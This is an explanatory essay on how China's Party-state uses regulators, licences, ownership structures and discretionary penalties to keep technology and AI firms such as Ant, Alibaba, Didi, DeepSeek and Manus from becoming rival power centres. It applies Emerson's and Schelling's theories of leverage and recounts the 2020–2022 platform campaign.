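# How the Chinese Communist Party Keeps Technology and AI Firms from Becoming Rival Powers

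## The Party, the regulators and the firms

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled China since 1949. During its first three decades in power, it eliminated almost all private business. Today private companies run the country's main shopping sites, payment apps, chat services and taxi apps, and they train its most capable AI models. The Party still expects these companies to follow its lead, and it has many ways to make them do so, including fines, licences, small shareholdings, Party branches inside firms, and orders that stop founders from leaving the country. Scholars, investors and foreign governments disagree about how much independence this leaves the companies.

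### How the Party stands above the government

China's government has a premier, ministries, a legislature and courts. The Party runs a second hierarchy beside it, from the capital down to the county, and at each level the Party secretary outranks the government official. Xi Jinping has been the Party's general secretary since 2012, and his power comes mainly from that post rather than from his lesser post as president. The seven-man Politburo Standing Committee, at the top of the Party, makes the most important decisions. The Party's personnel department picks the people who run the ministries, the regulators and the big state banks. Party committees also supervise the courts, so a company has little hope of persuading a judge to overturn something the leadership cares about. "Party-state" usually means the Party together with the government bodies it directs.

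The difference between the Party and the state still matters to a company. USCC's *The Chinese Government's Evolving Control of the Nonstate Sector* (2021) describes ministries as bound by legal procedures and the Party as free of such limits. It adds that outsiders often cannot tell how much the Party influenced a given decision. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises the US Congress on security risks in trade with China, and it tends to interpret the evidence pessimistically. But it also acknowledges that the state's power to direct firms often exceeds its knowledge of what they are doing. On this account, the Party puts members and money into companies partly to find out what goes on there.

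### What each body can do to a company

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data and public AI services. It is also the office of a Party commission that Xi chairs. It can tell app stores to remove an app, open a security review of a company's data, and block the company from sending that data abroad. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first register it with the CAC.

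The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, approves large investment projects and imports of AI chips. It also houses the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. That office's best-known case is Manus, which makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). In April 2026, the NDRC prohibited Manus's sale to Meta and told the parties to undo the deal, according to Anews' *Caught between great powers* (2026).

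The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) registers businesses, reviews mergers and enforces the Anti-Monopoly Law. It can fine a company up to 10% of the previous year's sales, and since 2022 it can multiply that fine by two to five in especially serious cases. The central bank licenses payment companies and can order a rectification, in which a firm restructures a business or changes its conduct under official supervision. Separate agencies regulate lending and the stock market, and the securities regulator helps decide whether a company may list its shares at home or abroad.

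Two other ministries have narrower powers. The commerce ministry keeps the list of technologies that need an export licence, so it can stop a company from selling a listed algorithm to a foreign buyer. The industry ministry grants the telecom licences that commercial websites need, orders apps to fix how they handle personal data, and guides the domestic chip industry.

The Party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection investigates Party members for corruption and disloyalty. It shares its staff with a state supervisory commission, which can hold suspects for months without a lawyer, including businessmen suspected of bribing officials. The police can detain executives or bar them from leaving China. The Ministry of State Security, the main intelligence service, can demand a company's cooperation under a 2017 law. In September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, warned that "hostile forces"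 could use AI against China's political and ideological security, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

These bodies can also act together. In 2021, six other agencies, including the police and state security, joined the CAC in an on-site review of the ride-hailing firm Didi. Local governments sometimes resist such efforts because large companies bring them taxes and jobs.

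### From banned to dominant

By the end of 1956 the Party had brought nearly all private industry under state control. After Mao's death it let small traders back in, at first with no more than seven employees, and in 1988 it amended the constitution to recognise private companies. Jiang Zemin, then general secretary, proposed officially admitting entrepreneurs to the Party in July 2001, and the 2002 Party congress changed the charter to allow it. Private Chinese start-ups took almost the whole internet market because the state had no old industry there to protect, wanted the technology, and blocked many of the strongest foreign competitors. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2023), in *The State and Capitalism in China*, follow this history up to what they call party-state capitalism, in which the Party steers private as well as state firms towards its political aims. They attribute the change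 only partly to Xi. In their account the Party was reacting to threats it saw at home and abroad, some of which predate him, and the change affects large, politically prominent companies far more than small ones.

### The firms

| Firm | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing; trains the Qwen models | A partnership of senior managers nominates most of the board; co-founder Jack Ma keeps a small stake |
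| Ant Group | Runs the payment app Alipay, with lending and investment products | No single shareholder since Ma gave up control in 2023; Alibaba owns about a third |
| Tencent | WeChat, games, cloud computing | Co-founder Ma Huateng runs it; the investment group Prosus is the largest shareholder |
| ByteDance | The video app Douyin, the Doubao chatbot; creator of TikTok | Founder Zhang Yiming, reportedly through shares with extra votes |
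| Didi | Ride-hailing | Co-founder Cheng Wei runs it; the founders' shares carry extra votes |
| DeepSeek | Trains AI models and releases them for anyone to download | Founder Liang Wenfeng |
| Moonshot AI | Trains the Kimi models | Founder Yang Zhilin leads it; Alibaba is a large investor |
| Z.ai (also Zhipu AI) | Trains the GLM models | A founding group from Tsinghua University; state funds hold stakes |
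| MiniMax | Trains text, speech and video models | Founder Yan Junjie |
| Manus | Makes an AI agent | Parent company Butterfly Effect, under chief executive Xiao Hong, with venture investors |

Ownership is clearest at DeepSeek, though even there the figures differ. Liang held nearly 90% before the company took its first outside money in June 2026, and he kept control afterwards by having most investors buy into a partnership he manages, according to unnamed people cited in a Wall Street Journal story that Mint ran as *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, a newsletter article based on company registry data, puts his control at roughly 84%.

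Manus has changed hands twice in a year. Meta announced its purchase at the end of 2025. After the NDRC's order, the founders' early backers planned to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026), which cites a report in The Information. By October Manus was independent again and had raised more than US$500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars.

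Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are very large companies, but China's AI business is still much smaller than America's. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's.

### The offshore holding structure

Chinese law bars or caps foreign ownership of many internet businesses, yet most of the large platforms relied on foreign money to grow. Their lawyers made this possible with a structure called the variable interest entity (VIE), which the web portal Sina pioneered for its New York listing in 2000.

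1. The founders, who are Chinese citizens, own a Chinese company that holds the licences and runs the service.
2. They also set up a holding company offshore, usually in the Cayman Islands, and foreign investors buy shares in that.
3. The Cayman company owns a subsidiary inside China, normally through Hong Kong.
4. The subsidiary signs contracts with the licensed company and its owners. The licensed company pays over its profits as service fees, and the owners sign away their votes, pledge their shares as security and grant an option to buy them.

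American accounting rules then let the Cayman company report the licensed company's results as its own. The name comes from those rules, in which a variable interest entity is a business that another company controls by some means other than owning its shares.

A foreigner who buys Alibaba shares in New York owns part of a Cayman company that holds contracts with Alibaba's licensed Chinese businesses, a structure known as a variable interest entity (VIE). Those contracts protect the investor only if Chinese courts will enforce them. In 2012 the Supreme People's Court voided an agreement under which a Hong Kong company had held shares in a Chinese bank through a mainland proxy, ruling that it disguised an unlawful purpose, and lawyers saw at once that courts could treat VIE contracts the same way. Beijing tolerated the structure for two decades without endorsing it. The foreign investment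 law that took effect in 2020 does not mention it, and since 2023 companies that use it have had to file with the securities regulator before listing abroad.

This arrangement is convenient for the state because the licences, the staff and usually the founders are in China, while the foreign shareholders hold contracts that a regulator could declare unlawful. Companies disclose this risk in their share prospectuses. Officials have never had to declare a major platform's contracts unlawful, and doing so would badly damage foreign investors' confidence in China, which is a reason to doubt that they would do it lightly.

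### Where Chinese AI stands late in 2026

Chinese developers are behind the American frontier, most likely by six to nine months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of four to 14. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that US government evaluators tested the model in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag on cyber tasks for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best model that anyone can download. Public release dates probably understate the gap, because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what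 happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the gap for this reason.

Other measures make the race look closer. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at only 3% in October 2026, based on scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic's model on the LiveBench tests. Stanford's AI Index had found a gap of 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). A small difference in score can still take half a year to close, so these numbers do not really contradict the estimates in months. Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September. On 27 November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the leading American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro,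 scored 47, but warned that the index had just changed its method.

The larger difference is in compute, the specialised chips and data centres that AI needs. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs. A Chinese think-tank puts projected AI spending for 2026 at about $220 billion in China and $840 billion in the United States, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026).

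Chinese labs have made up some of the difference through distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, though Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. American companies have now made distillation harder, and on 19 November a US rule restricted Chinese firms' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Unnamed people told Reuters that Z.ai's next flagship model was already late and that Moonshot's might slip to the middle of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

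### Main events, 2018 to 2026

- March 2018: The legislature writes the Party's leadership into the body of the constitution and approves the creation of SAMR.
- April 2018: Regulators close a ByteDance joke app, and Zhang Yiming publishes an apology.
- April 2020: A state-backed fund takes 1% of an affiliate of the social network Weibo.
- August 2020: The commerce ministry adds recommendation algorithms to its export-control list.
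- 24 October 2020: Jack Ma criticises financial regulation in a speech in Shanghai.
- 3 November 2020: The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspends Ant's listing.
- 10 April 2021: SAMR fines Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan.
- April 2021: A state-backed company takes 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary.
- 30 June 2021: Didi lists in New York; the CAC announces a review two days later.
- 1 September 2021: The Data Security Law takes effect.
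- 1 March 2022: Rules on recommendation algorithms take effect.
- 21 July 2022: The CAC fines Didi 8 billion yuan.
- 7 January 2023: Ant announces that Ma will give up control.
- 7 July 2023: Financial regulators announce fines of 7.1 billion yuan on Ant.
- 15 August 2023: Rules on public generative AI services take effect.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
- 17 February 2025: Xi meets leading entrepreneurs, Ma among them.
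- 20 May 2025: The Private Economy Promotion Law takes effect.
- Mid-2025: Manus moves its core staff to Singapore.
- 31 July 2025: The CAC summons the American chipmaker Nvidia over its H20 chip.
- December 2025: Meta announces its purchase of Manus.
- January 2026: Z.ai and MiniMax list in Hong Kong.
- March 2026: Press reports describe a bar on two Manus co-founders leaving China.
- April 2026: The NDRC orders the parties to withdraw the Manus deal.
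- June 2026: DeepSeek closes its first outside funding round.
- 11 August 2026: Manus confirms its separation from Meta.
- 8 October 2026: Manus's parent company announces its new funding.
- 19 November 2026: The US rule on overseas computing takes effect.

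## What makes a firm a rival power, and what leverage is

A rival power centre is an organisation that can defy the rulers on a matter they care about and survive their response. Most large companies do not meet both conditions. A furniture chain may ignore official advice on sofa prices for years because the leadership does not care about them. A website that publishes a forbidden speech defies the rulers on something they care about, but does not survive if it loses its licence the next morning. Survival here means that the people who chose to defy the rulers remain in charge and could do so again. A company is therefore no longer a rival if officials replace its founder with an obedient manager, even if it continues to operate.

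Wealth alone doesn't make a firm a rival power. A company with billions in the bank can still be helpless if the state owns the bank and can refuse to renew the company's licence. A lobby may be very influential, but it has to persuade the rulers to change their decision, and it loses when they refuse. A firm the state finds useful is harder to classify, because the rulers may tolerate some disobedience to keep what it supplies.

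The American political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that business as a whole always enjoys this kind of indulgence. His 1977 book *Politics and Markets*, as summarised in Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business*, argues that a government in a market economy can offer companies inducements to invest or hire but cannot order them to. Because unemployment can bring a government down, ministers defer to business leaders without being bribed. In a later essay Lindblom called the market a prison, because many reforms bring on their own punishment. Farrelly's *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007) gives the example of a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight and causes mass unemployment and capital flight.

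The power to withhold investment is real, but it belongs mostly to investors collectively, and one company that holds back its money rarely worries a national government. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, also points out that scholars who stressed the state's dependence on capital struggled to explain why business so often loses political fights. Lindblom was also writing about elected governments. A ruling party that faces no election has less to fear from one bad economic year, and under party-state capitalism it can tell state banks to lend and state companies to hire. Chinese local governments that need a company's taxes are much closer to the position Lindblom described.

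### Ownership, control, influence and leverage

Owning a firm means holding its shares, which carry a claim on profits and usually a vote. Controlling it means being able to decide what it does, including who runs it. The people who own a firm are often not the ones who control it, as in the offshore structures that most of the large platforms use.

Influence is broader, since it covers any change that one party produces in another's conduct, whether by argument, friendship or fear. The psychologists French and Raven (1959), in *The Bases of Social Power*, treated influence as power in use and measured a person's power by the most influence he could exert, even if he usually exerts less.

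Leverage is a narrower kind of power. A state has leverage over a firm when it can make the firm comply by credibly threatening a loss larger than what the firm would gain from defiance. The state can have leverage over a company without owning any of it, and can keep that leverage for years without using it.

Leverage is hard to observe. A chief executive who praises a Party policy may be frightened, agree with it, or want a subsidy. The clearest evidence comes from cases where a firm wanted to do something else, had already started, and gave it up.

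### Power as dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the standard account of where such power comes from. He argued that power belongs to a relationship, so that it makes no sense to call someone powerful without adding over whom. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, put this in an equation, in which P stands for power and D for dependence:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

One party depends more on another the more it wants what the other can grant or withhold, and less the more easily it can get that elsewhere. A Chinese payments company badly wants a payments licence, which only the central bank issues, so the central bank has great power over it. The company may want capital just as badly, but if ten investors are offering it, none of them has much power over the company.

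Power in one area extends to others. Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome, in any field of action. A company that depends on officials for its licence may therefore give way to them on what appears on its news page.

By the same equation, a firm has power over a state that depends on it. Emerson defined power advantage as the difference between the two sides' power over each other. If both depend heavily on each other, neither may have an advantage, but each can still hurt the other badly.

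Emerson then worked out four ways the weaker side can reduce its disadvantage. Each has an obvious equivalent for a Chinese company, and the state can counter most of them.

| Emerson's route | What a firm can do | How the state can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Want less of what the stronger side controls | Give up a licensed business, or the home market | It seldom needs to, as few platforms could live without Chinese users |
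| Get it from someone else | Raise money, rent compute or find customers abroad | Restrict foreign listings, technology exports and travel |
| Make the stronger side want more from you | Become the best supplier of a technology the Party prizes | Support several competitors |
| Deny the stronger side its alternatives | Combine with other firms so that officials cannot replace any one of them | Break up alliances and reward firms that stay out |

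He also described cost reduction, in which the weaker side changes its own values until obeying no longer hurts. A founder who comes to share the Party's aims will find its orders easier to follow, but the Party will have just as much power over him.

*Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman 1978) distinguishes between leaving a bad ruler or supplier (exit) and staying to complain (voice). It traces the political use of exit to Montesquieu, who welcomed the bill of exchange, an early means of moving money across borders, because a king could not easily seize wealth he could not find. Adam Smith made a similar point about taxes, since an owner of movable capital could take it to another country.

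Hirschman himself was less optimistic about exit, noting that the rich of his day used capital flight to block fair taxes and social reform. He also compared two governments that were losing people in the 1950s. Ireland adopted an economic plan to give its citizens a reason to stay, while East Germany built the Berlin Wall.

Hirschman expected owners of capital who cannot leave to rely on voice, trying hard to shape public opinion and policy. A state that keeps its companies from leaving should therefore expect more lobbying from them. The Party can contain this by controlling where companies can express their views, and admitting entrepreneurs as members gave them a channel that it supervises.

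### Three firms that might qualify

A platform that shapes public opinion has the means to act against the rulers on a matter they care about, since it can push a story to millions of people or bury it. Whether it could survive their response depends partly on its users. *Are We All Amazon Primed* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2019) argues that companies such as Amazon and Google get political protection from consumers' tacit loyalty, because politicians are afraid to disrupt services that people rely on every day. This protection, which the paper calls platform power, weakens when people start to think as citizens rather than consumers, for instance about a platform's effect on elections.

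Culpepper and Thelen studied rich democracies. User loyalty protects a platform much less in China, where users cannot vote a regulator out and can usually switch to a competing app. Officials can also remove the app from app stores. The platform fails the survival test unless shutting it down would cause unrest that the leadership fears more than the defiance.

If officials closed a payments firm that most households use, shops would be unable to take payments within hours, so a threat to close it is hard to believe. But officials can order a rectification, cap a profitable product or push out the founder without interrupting payments. These measures would end the founder's independence, so the firm is not a rival. It would become one if only its own staff could run the system and they refused to work for anyone else.

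China has several AI developers with models of similar quality, so the state can do without any one of them. The developers need chips and permission from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to serve the public. On these facts, none of them is a rival power centre.

Model weights can either reduce or increase a firm's leverage. Officials who seize the weights and have enough compute can run the model without the founder, which they could not do with a founder's business sense. But they cannot recall a copy that has left the country. This assumes that a developer's models cannot protect it from the police, which would no longer hold if the developer had a decisive AI capability.

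### When a threat works

Two conditions have to hold for leverage to work. The firm complies if

q × D > G

where q is the chance that the state detects the defiance and acts on it, D is the firm's loss if it does, and G is what the firm gains by defying. The threat is credible only if

C < B

where C is what carrying out the punishment costs the state and B is what the state gains by enforcing obedience.

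The condition on the state comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Some threats only tell the other side what one would do anyway, while others concern acts that would also hurt the threatener, such as calling an expensive strike over a few cents. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that threats of the second kind have no effect unless the threatener can show that he would still have a reason to carry them out after they failed to deter.

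A government that punishes a big company loses tax revenue, jobs and some investors' confidence. Schelling argued that carrying out a threat can still be worthwhile because it makes later threats easier to believe. He noted that a union facing many employers can stake its reputation on a wage dispute in a way that an employer with one plant cannot. The Chinese state deals with thousands of companies, so most of B may consist of the future obedience of firms that it is not punishing. Those firms have to hear about the punishment, which is a reason to fine a company in public.

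A threat's credibility depends on how C compares with B, not on whether the state would lose less than the firm. Schelling rejected the idea that the side with less to lose wins. The owner of a new car can threaten to ram an old one, and the threat works if the other driver believes it, even though the new car would suffer more damage. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, also argues that a credible threat need not hurt its target more than the person making it.

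Suppose regulators tell a video platform to drop a new service that would earn it 2 billion yuan (G). All the numbers in this example are invented. If the platform launches the service anyway, there is a 30% chance (q = 0.3) that regulators will notice and suspend its main app, which would cost it 20 billion (D). The expected loss is 0.3 × 20 = 6 billion, which is more than the service would earn, so the platform complies. The threat is credible because the suspension would cost the state 5 billion (C) but win obedience from this firm and others worth 8 billion (B).

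Changing any one of these numbers can break the leverage:

| What changes | Invented new value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators rarely notice such services | q falls from 0.3 to 0.05 | Expected loss is 1, less than the gain of 2: the firm defies |
| The platform moves most of its business abroad | D falls from 20 to 5 | Expected loss is 1.5, less than 2: the firm defies |
| The service turns out to be a huge success | G rises from 2 to 7 | Expected loss is 6, less than 7: the firm defies |
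| Hospitals and shops come to rely on the app | C rises from 5 to 12 | Punishment costs the state more than the 8 it gains: the threat is empty |
| No other firm would hear of the punishment | B falls from 8 to 3 | Punishment costs 5 and gains 3: the threat is empty |

The two conditions are connected through q, which includes the chance that the state will act. Once a firm sees that punishing it would do the state more harm than good, it will estimate q as close to zero, however good the regulators are at detecting defiance.

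The state can often restore its leverage with a smaller punishment. If suspending the app would now hurt the state too much, it can impose a fine of 8 and lose only 1 itself. The firm's expected loss is then 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, slightly more than its gain of 2. Leverage fails completely only when no available punishment meets both conditions.

Money is also a poor measure of D and G in some cases. A founder who might go to prison faces a D that can't be priced, and one who defies the state out of conviction may value G far above its profits, so officials have to guess at both. Their threats can also come too late. Schelling advised anyone who expects a threat to act before the other side makes it, and a threat can't stop a developer from publishing model weights it has already released.

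### Rules and discretion

A state can use the same penalties in two ways. It can apply a rule evenly, so that every company that breaks it gets the same penalty, or it can let officials choose which offenders to punish and when.

A rule that applies equally to all companies also limits the officials. Emerson's example was a university dean, who can make a professor hand in his grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean tells the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty will side with the professor. Companies that all face the same unfair rule likewise have a reason to resist together. When officials single out one company, its competitors have a reason to keep quiet because they may gain customers from its trouble.

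Officials' discretion works best where most companies have something to hide or depend on their tolerance, as the platforms do for their offshore structures. Officials can then hurt a particular company without a new law, by no longer tolerating an arrangement it depends on.

Uncertainty about the limits can then lead firms to avoid things that nobody has forbidden. Suppose no regulator has said anything about the invented platform's new service, and the company thinks there is a 15% chance that officials will object after the launch and impose the loss of 20. Its expected loss is 3 and its expected gain is 2, so it drops the service, and the country goes without something officials might have accepted. A clear rule allowing the service would have let it go ahead.

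But uncertainty helps the state only up to a point. The sum q × D > G assumes that a company that obeys is safe. If obedient companies also get punished, with some probability r, then what obedience buys is only the difference, and the condition becomes

(q − r) × D > G

If q is 0.3 and r is an invented 0.22, defying adds only (0.3 − 0.22) × 20 = 1.6 to the platform's expected loss, less than the 2 it gains, so it might as well launch the service. Vague limits therefore make companies more careful as long as they believe that careful companies are left alone, and random punishment destroys that belief. Companies judge this mainly by what happened to earlier offenders, including how officials treated them after they gave in.

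## The halted Ant listing and the 2020–2022 campaign against platforms

Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, is the earlier offender that Chinese technology companies know best. In October 2020 it was days away from the largest share offering in history. By July 2023 it had lost the listing, rebuilt its lending business under supervision, taken control away from its founder and been fined about 7 billion yuan, though Alipay kept operating throughout.

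### How regulators stopped the listing

Ant called itself a technology company, but almost 90% of its revenue came from financial services, according to Angela Huyue Zhang's legal study *Agility Over Stability* (2022). Its small loans worried regulators most. Ant found the borrowers and arranged the loans, but banks put up about 98% of the money and took almost all of the loss when a borrower defaulted. Investors still valued Ant as a technology company, and technology shares then cost about four times as much as bank shares relative to profits.

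The central bank had objected to this for years. It would have to rescue any bank that failed, so it had reason to worry about reckless lending. In 2018 it was drafting stricter capital rules for companies like Ant. After Ant applied to list, it issued draft guidelines that would treat Ant as a financial holding company, which must hold capital against all its financial businesses. Meanwhile, the securities regulator was hurrying Ant's application through because it wanted a famous company on the STAR Market, Shanghai's new board for technology firms.

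Jack Ma spoke at a finance conference in Shanghai on 24 October, the day after Ant set its share price. According to an unofficial translation by the blog Interconnected, he said he had been torn about speaking at all. He compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank capital, to a seniors' club, and said that medicine for the old would make a young financial system ill. He argued that China hardly had a financial system, so worrying about systemic risk made no sense. He accused banks of a "pawnshop mentality" because they asked for collateral when they could have judged borrowers by their data. He said that nobody could run an airport with the rules for a railway station. He cited Xi twice in support. Most of the speech argued for Ant's way of lending, and Zhang interprets it as a last attempt to lobby against rules that Ma could see coming.

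The financial magazine Caixin replied two days later with *Jack Ma Needs a Refresher on How Financial Regulation Works* (2020). On 28 October, 21st Century Business Herald's *Maintaining financial security a top priority* (2020) argued that a regulator has to put financial security ahead of making room for new businesses. A newspaper affiliated with the central bank then ran three commentaries in three days, accusing Ant of posing as a technology company to escape regulation and of encouraging students to overspend. On 31 October a committee under Vice-Premier Liu He, who oversaw all the financial regulators, decided that companies doing similar financial business should face the same rules.

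On Monday 2 November officials from the central bank, the banking regulator, the securities regulator and the foreign exchange administration summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives, Eric Jing and Simon Hu, as Pandaily's *Shanghai and Hong Kong Halt Ant Group's IPO* (2020) reported. The same day regulators published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30% of any joint loan with a bank. Ant's prospectus reported about 2.15 trillion yuan of credit on its platform. Ant's own 2% share was around 43 billion yuan. A 30% share would have been about 645 billion, so Ant would have had to raise a great deal of capital or lend much less.

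The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day. Its notice, *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group* (2020), gave two grounds: the summons, and a change in the regulatory environment that Ant had reported. In it, the exchange concluded that Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing, but did not accuse the company of any breach. Ant suspended the Hong Kong listing less than an hour later, according to CGTN's *Ant Group's IPO in Shanghai and Hong Kong halted* (2020). Trading was due to start on 5 November. Fortune (2020) put the size of the offering at $35 billion, while Reuters' *Ant Group's US$37b listing suspended in Shanghai and HK* (2020) put it at $37 billion.

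On 5 November Ant and its banks called off the Shanghai offering and arranged refunds. The exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group* (2021) describes the cancellation as a decision by the company and its underwriters, which the exchange respected and supported. It does not mention that the exchange had ordered a halt two days before the cancellation.

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed officials, reported on 12 November that Xi had personally decided to halt the listing. Zhang relies on that story for the claim that the speech angered the leaders. No published document confirms the report.

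### What Ant had to give up

The same regulators summoned Ant again on 26 December 2020 and told it to separate its payment service from its lending, meet strict capital requirements in every financial business, and reorganise as a financial holding company with barriers between payments, banking, insurance and investment. The reorganisation would let the central bank see the whole group, including money that moved between its parts. Zhang writes that Ant seemed slow to act, and that regulators called it back in April 2021 with stricter and more specific demands.

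The rectification took more than two and a half years. Ant moved its consumer loans into a separate company supervised by the banking regulator. On 30 December 2022 officials approved a plan to raise $1.5 billion for that company, and a firm owned by the city of Hangzhou became its second-largest shareholder, according to TechNode's *Jack Ma gives up control of Ant Group* (2023). The central bank also pressed Ant to put its credit data into a new company with state shareholders. In June 2022 the press reported that officials were reconsidering the listing. Officials and Ant both denied this, according to KrASIA's *US-listed China stocks tank after Ant IPO revival reports denied*, and Ant said it was concentrating on rectification.

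On 7 January 2023 Ant announced that Ma would give up control. Alibaba's stock exchange filing, *Ant Group Announced Changes to Major Shareholders' Voting Structure* (2023), describes the change. Two partnerships, Junhan and Junao, together held more than half of Ant. The same company was general partner of both and decided how they voted, and an agreement gave Ma control over its decisions. Ma and the company's other shareholders ended the agreement, and Junhan switched to a new general partner. Each general partner now has five equal owners, and Ma is one of the ten.

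China Banking News reports that this cut Ma's voting rights from 53.46% to 6.208%. Reuters' *Ant Group says Jack Ma relinquishes control of company* (2023) calculates his new share as 6.2% and says only that he had more than 50% before. The figures are consistent, because Junhan held about 31% of Ant and a fifth of that is 6.2%. But Ma probably cannot cast even those votes alone, since no single person controls either general partner.

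According to the filing, the change left every shareholder's economic interest as it was, so Ma lost control of Ant but kept his claim on its profits. The loss of control mattered more for preventing a rival centre of power, because the man who had defied the regulators was no longer in charge. The change also delayed any new listing, since Chinese exchanges make a company wait up to three years after a change of control.

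Financial regulators imposed the closing fine on 7 July 2023, taking 7.12 billion yuan from Ant and its subsidiaries, including confiscated gains. They said that most of the big platforms' financial problems had been corrected. Ant then offered to buy back some of its shares at a price that valued the company at about 567 billion yuan, almost three-quarters less than the 2.1 trillion or so implied by the listing price it set in October 2020. Part of that loss reflects a general fall in Chinese technology shares.

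### The wider campaign

On 11 December 2020 the Politburo named as priorities stronger antitrust enforcement and preventing the "excessive expansion of capital" (officials usually translate this as "disorderly expansion"). Agencies that had moved slowly for years now competed to show results, each using its existing powers.

| Tool | Main target | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Financial supervision | Ant | Stopped the listing, ordered a restructuring, fined it 7.12 billion yuan |
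| Antitrust | Alibaba | Fined it 18.23 billion yuan |
| Antitrust | Meituan (food delivery) | Fined it 3.44 billion yuan |
| Cybersecurity review | Didi | Removed its app from stores, blocked new users, fined it 8.03 billion yuan |
| Outright ban | Tutoring companies | Forbade profit from teaching core school subjects |
| Limits on use | Game companies | Cut minors to about three hours a week; approved no new games for eight months |

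The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) opened its investigation of Alibaba on 24 December 2020. Alibaba had made merchants choose between its shopping sites and competitors' sites such as JD.com, a practice known as "pick one from two". Merchants who refused lost their place in promotions and were ranked lower in search results. JD.com had complained about this in 2015, but for five years regulators did little more than impose small fines under other laws, and companies treated those fines as a cost of business.

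SAMR finished its investigation of Alibaba in under four months, though large antitrust cases can take years. It fined the company 18.23 billion yuan ($2.78 billion), or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales (Khoo, Lai and Tian 2025, *The Alibaba Antitrust Saga*). The law allowed up to 10%. SAMR also required Alibaba to file compliance reports for three years and made sixteen requests that were not legally binding and went well beyond antitrust. Alibaba promised to spend billions on lower fees for merchants.

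SAMR and three other central agencies then called in 34 technology companies and gave them a month to correct similar conduct. All 34 published promises to obey. Zhang notes that JD.com's promise covered consumer protection, e-commerce, advertising and pricing laws as well as antitrust law.

The Meituan case began in April 2021 and ended on 8 October with a fine of 3.44 billion yuan, 3% of the company's 2020 domestic sales, for the same kind of exclusive dealing. The two fines add up to the $3.3 billion that Zhang reports. SAMR also blocked a merger of two game-streaming sites, Huya and Douyu, made Tencent's music business give up exclusive contracts with record labels, and penalised companies for many old takeovers they had never reported. It could fine them at most 500,000 yuan for each unreported deal, and it reversed none of those takeovers.

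Didi's trouble came from listing in New York on 30 June 2021. The CAC had reportedly urged it to review its data security first. Two days after the listing, the CAC announced an investigation and stopped Didi from signing up new users, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the app. Existing users could still order cars. By 27 July the shares had lost 43% since the listing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Investment Warning for Chinese Platform Companies*. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022. On 21 July the CAC fined it 8.03 billion yuan, and fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. Didi was allowed to sign up new users again in January 2023, after 18 months.

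The CAC also investigated the recruitment site BOSS Zhipin and the truck-booking service Full Truck Alliance, both of which had listed in America that June. It then required companies holding data on more than a million users to pass a security review before listing abroad.

The tutoring companies had no similar chance to recover. On 24 July 2021 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, jointly ordered every company that taught core school subjects to become a non-profit. The order also barred them from raising money on stock markets or from foreigners, and from giving lessons at weekends or in school holidays. The stated aim was to reduce pupils' workload and parents' costs. Yu Minhong, founder of New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, said in January 2022 that it had dismissed 60,000 people and lost 80% of its revenue.

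Game companies lost much less. From 1 September 2021, the press regulator let people under 18 play online games only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Tencent said players under 16 accounted for less than 3% of its game revenue in China. The regulator hurt the companies more by approving no new games between late July 2021 and April 2022, since no company can sell a game in China without a licence.

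### What the campaign cost, as far as anyone has measured it

Economists have mostly measured the cost through share prices. In an event study, they estimate how a share normally moves with the market and treat the rest as the effect of the news:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return on a given day and M is the market's. The constants α and β come from an earlier, quieter period. If a share that usually moves in step with the market falls 10% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is about −9%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of these daily figures over several days.

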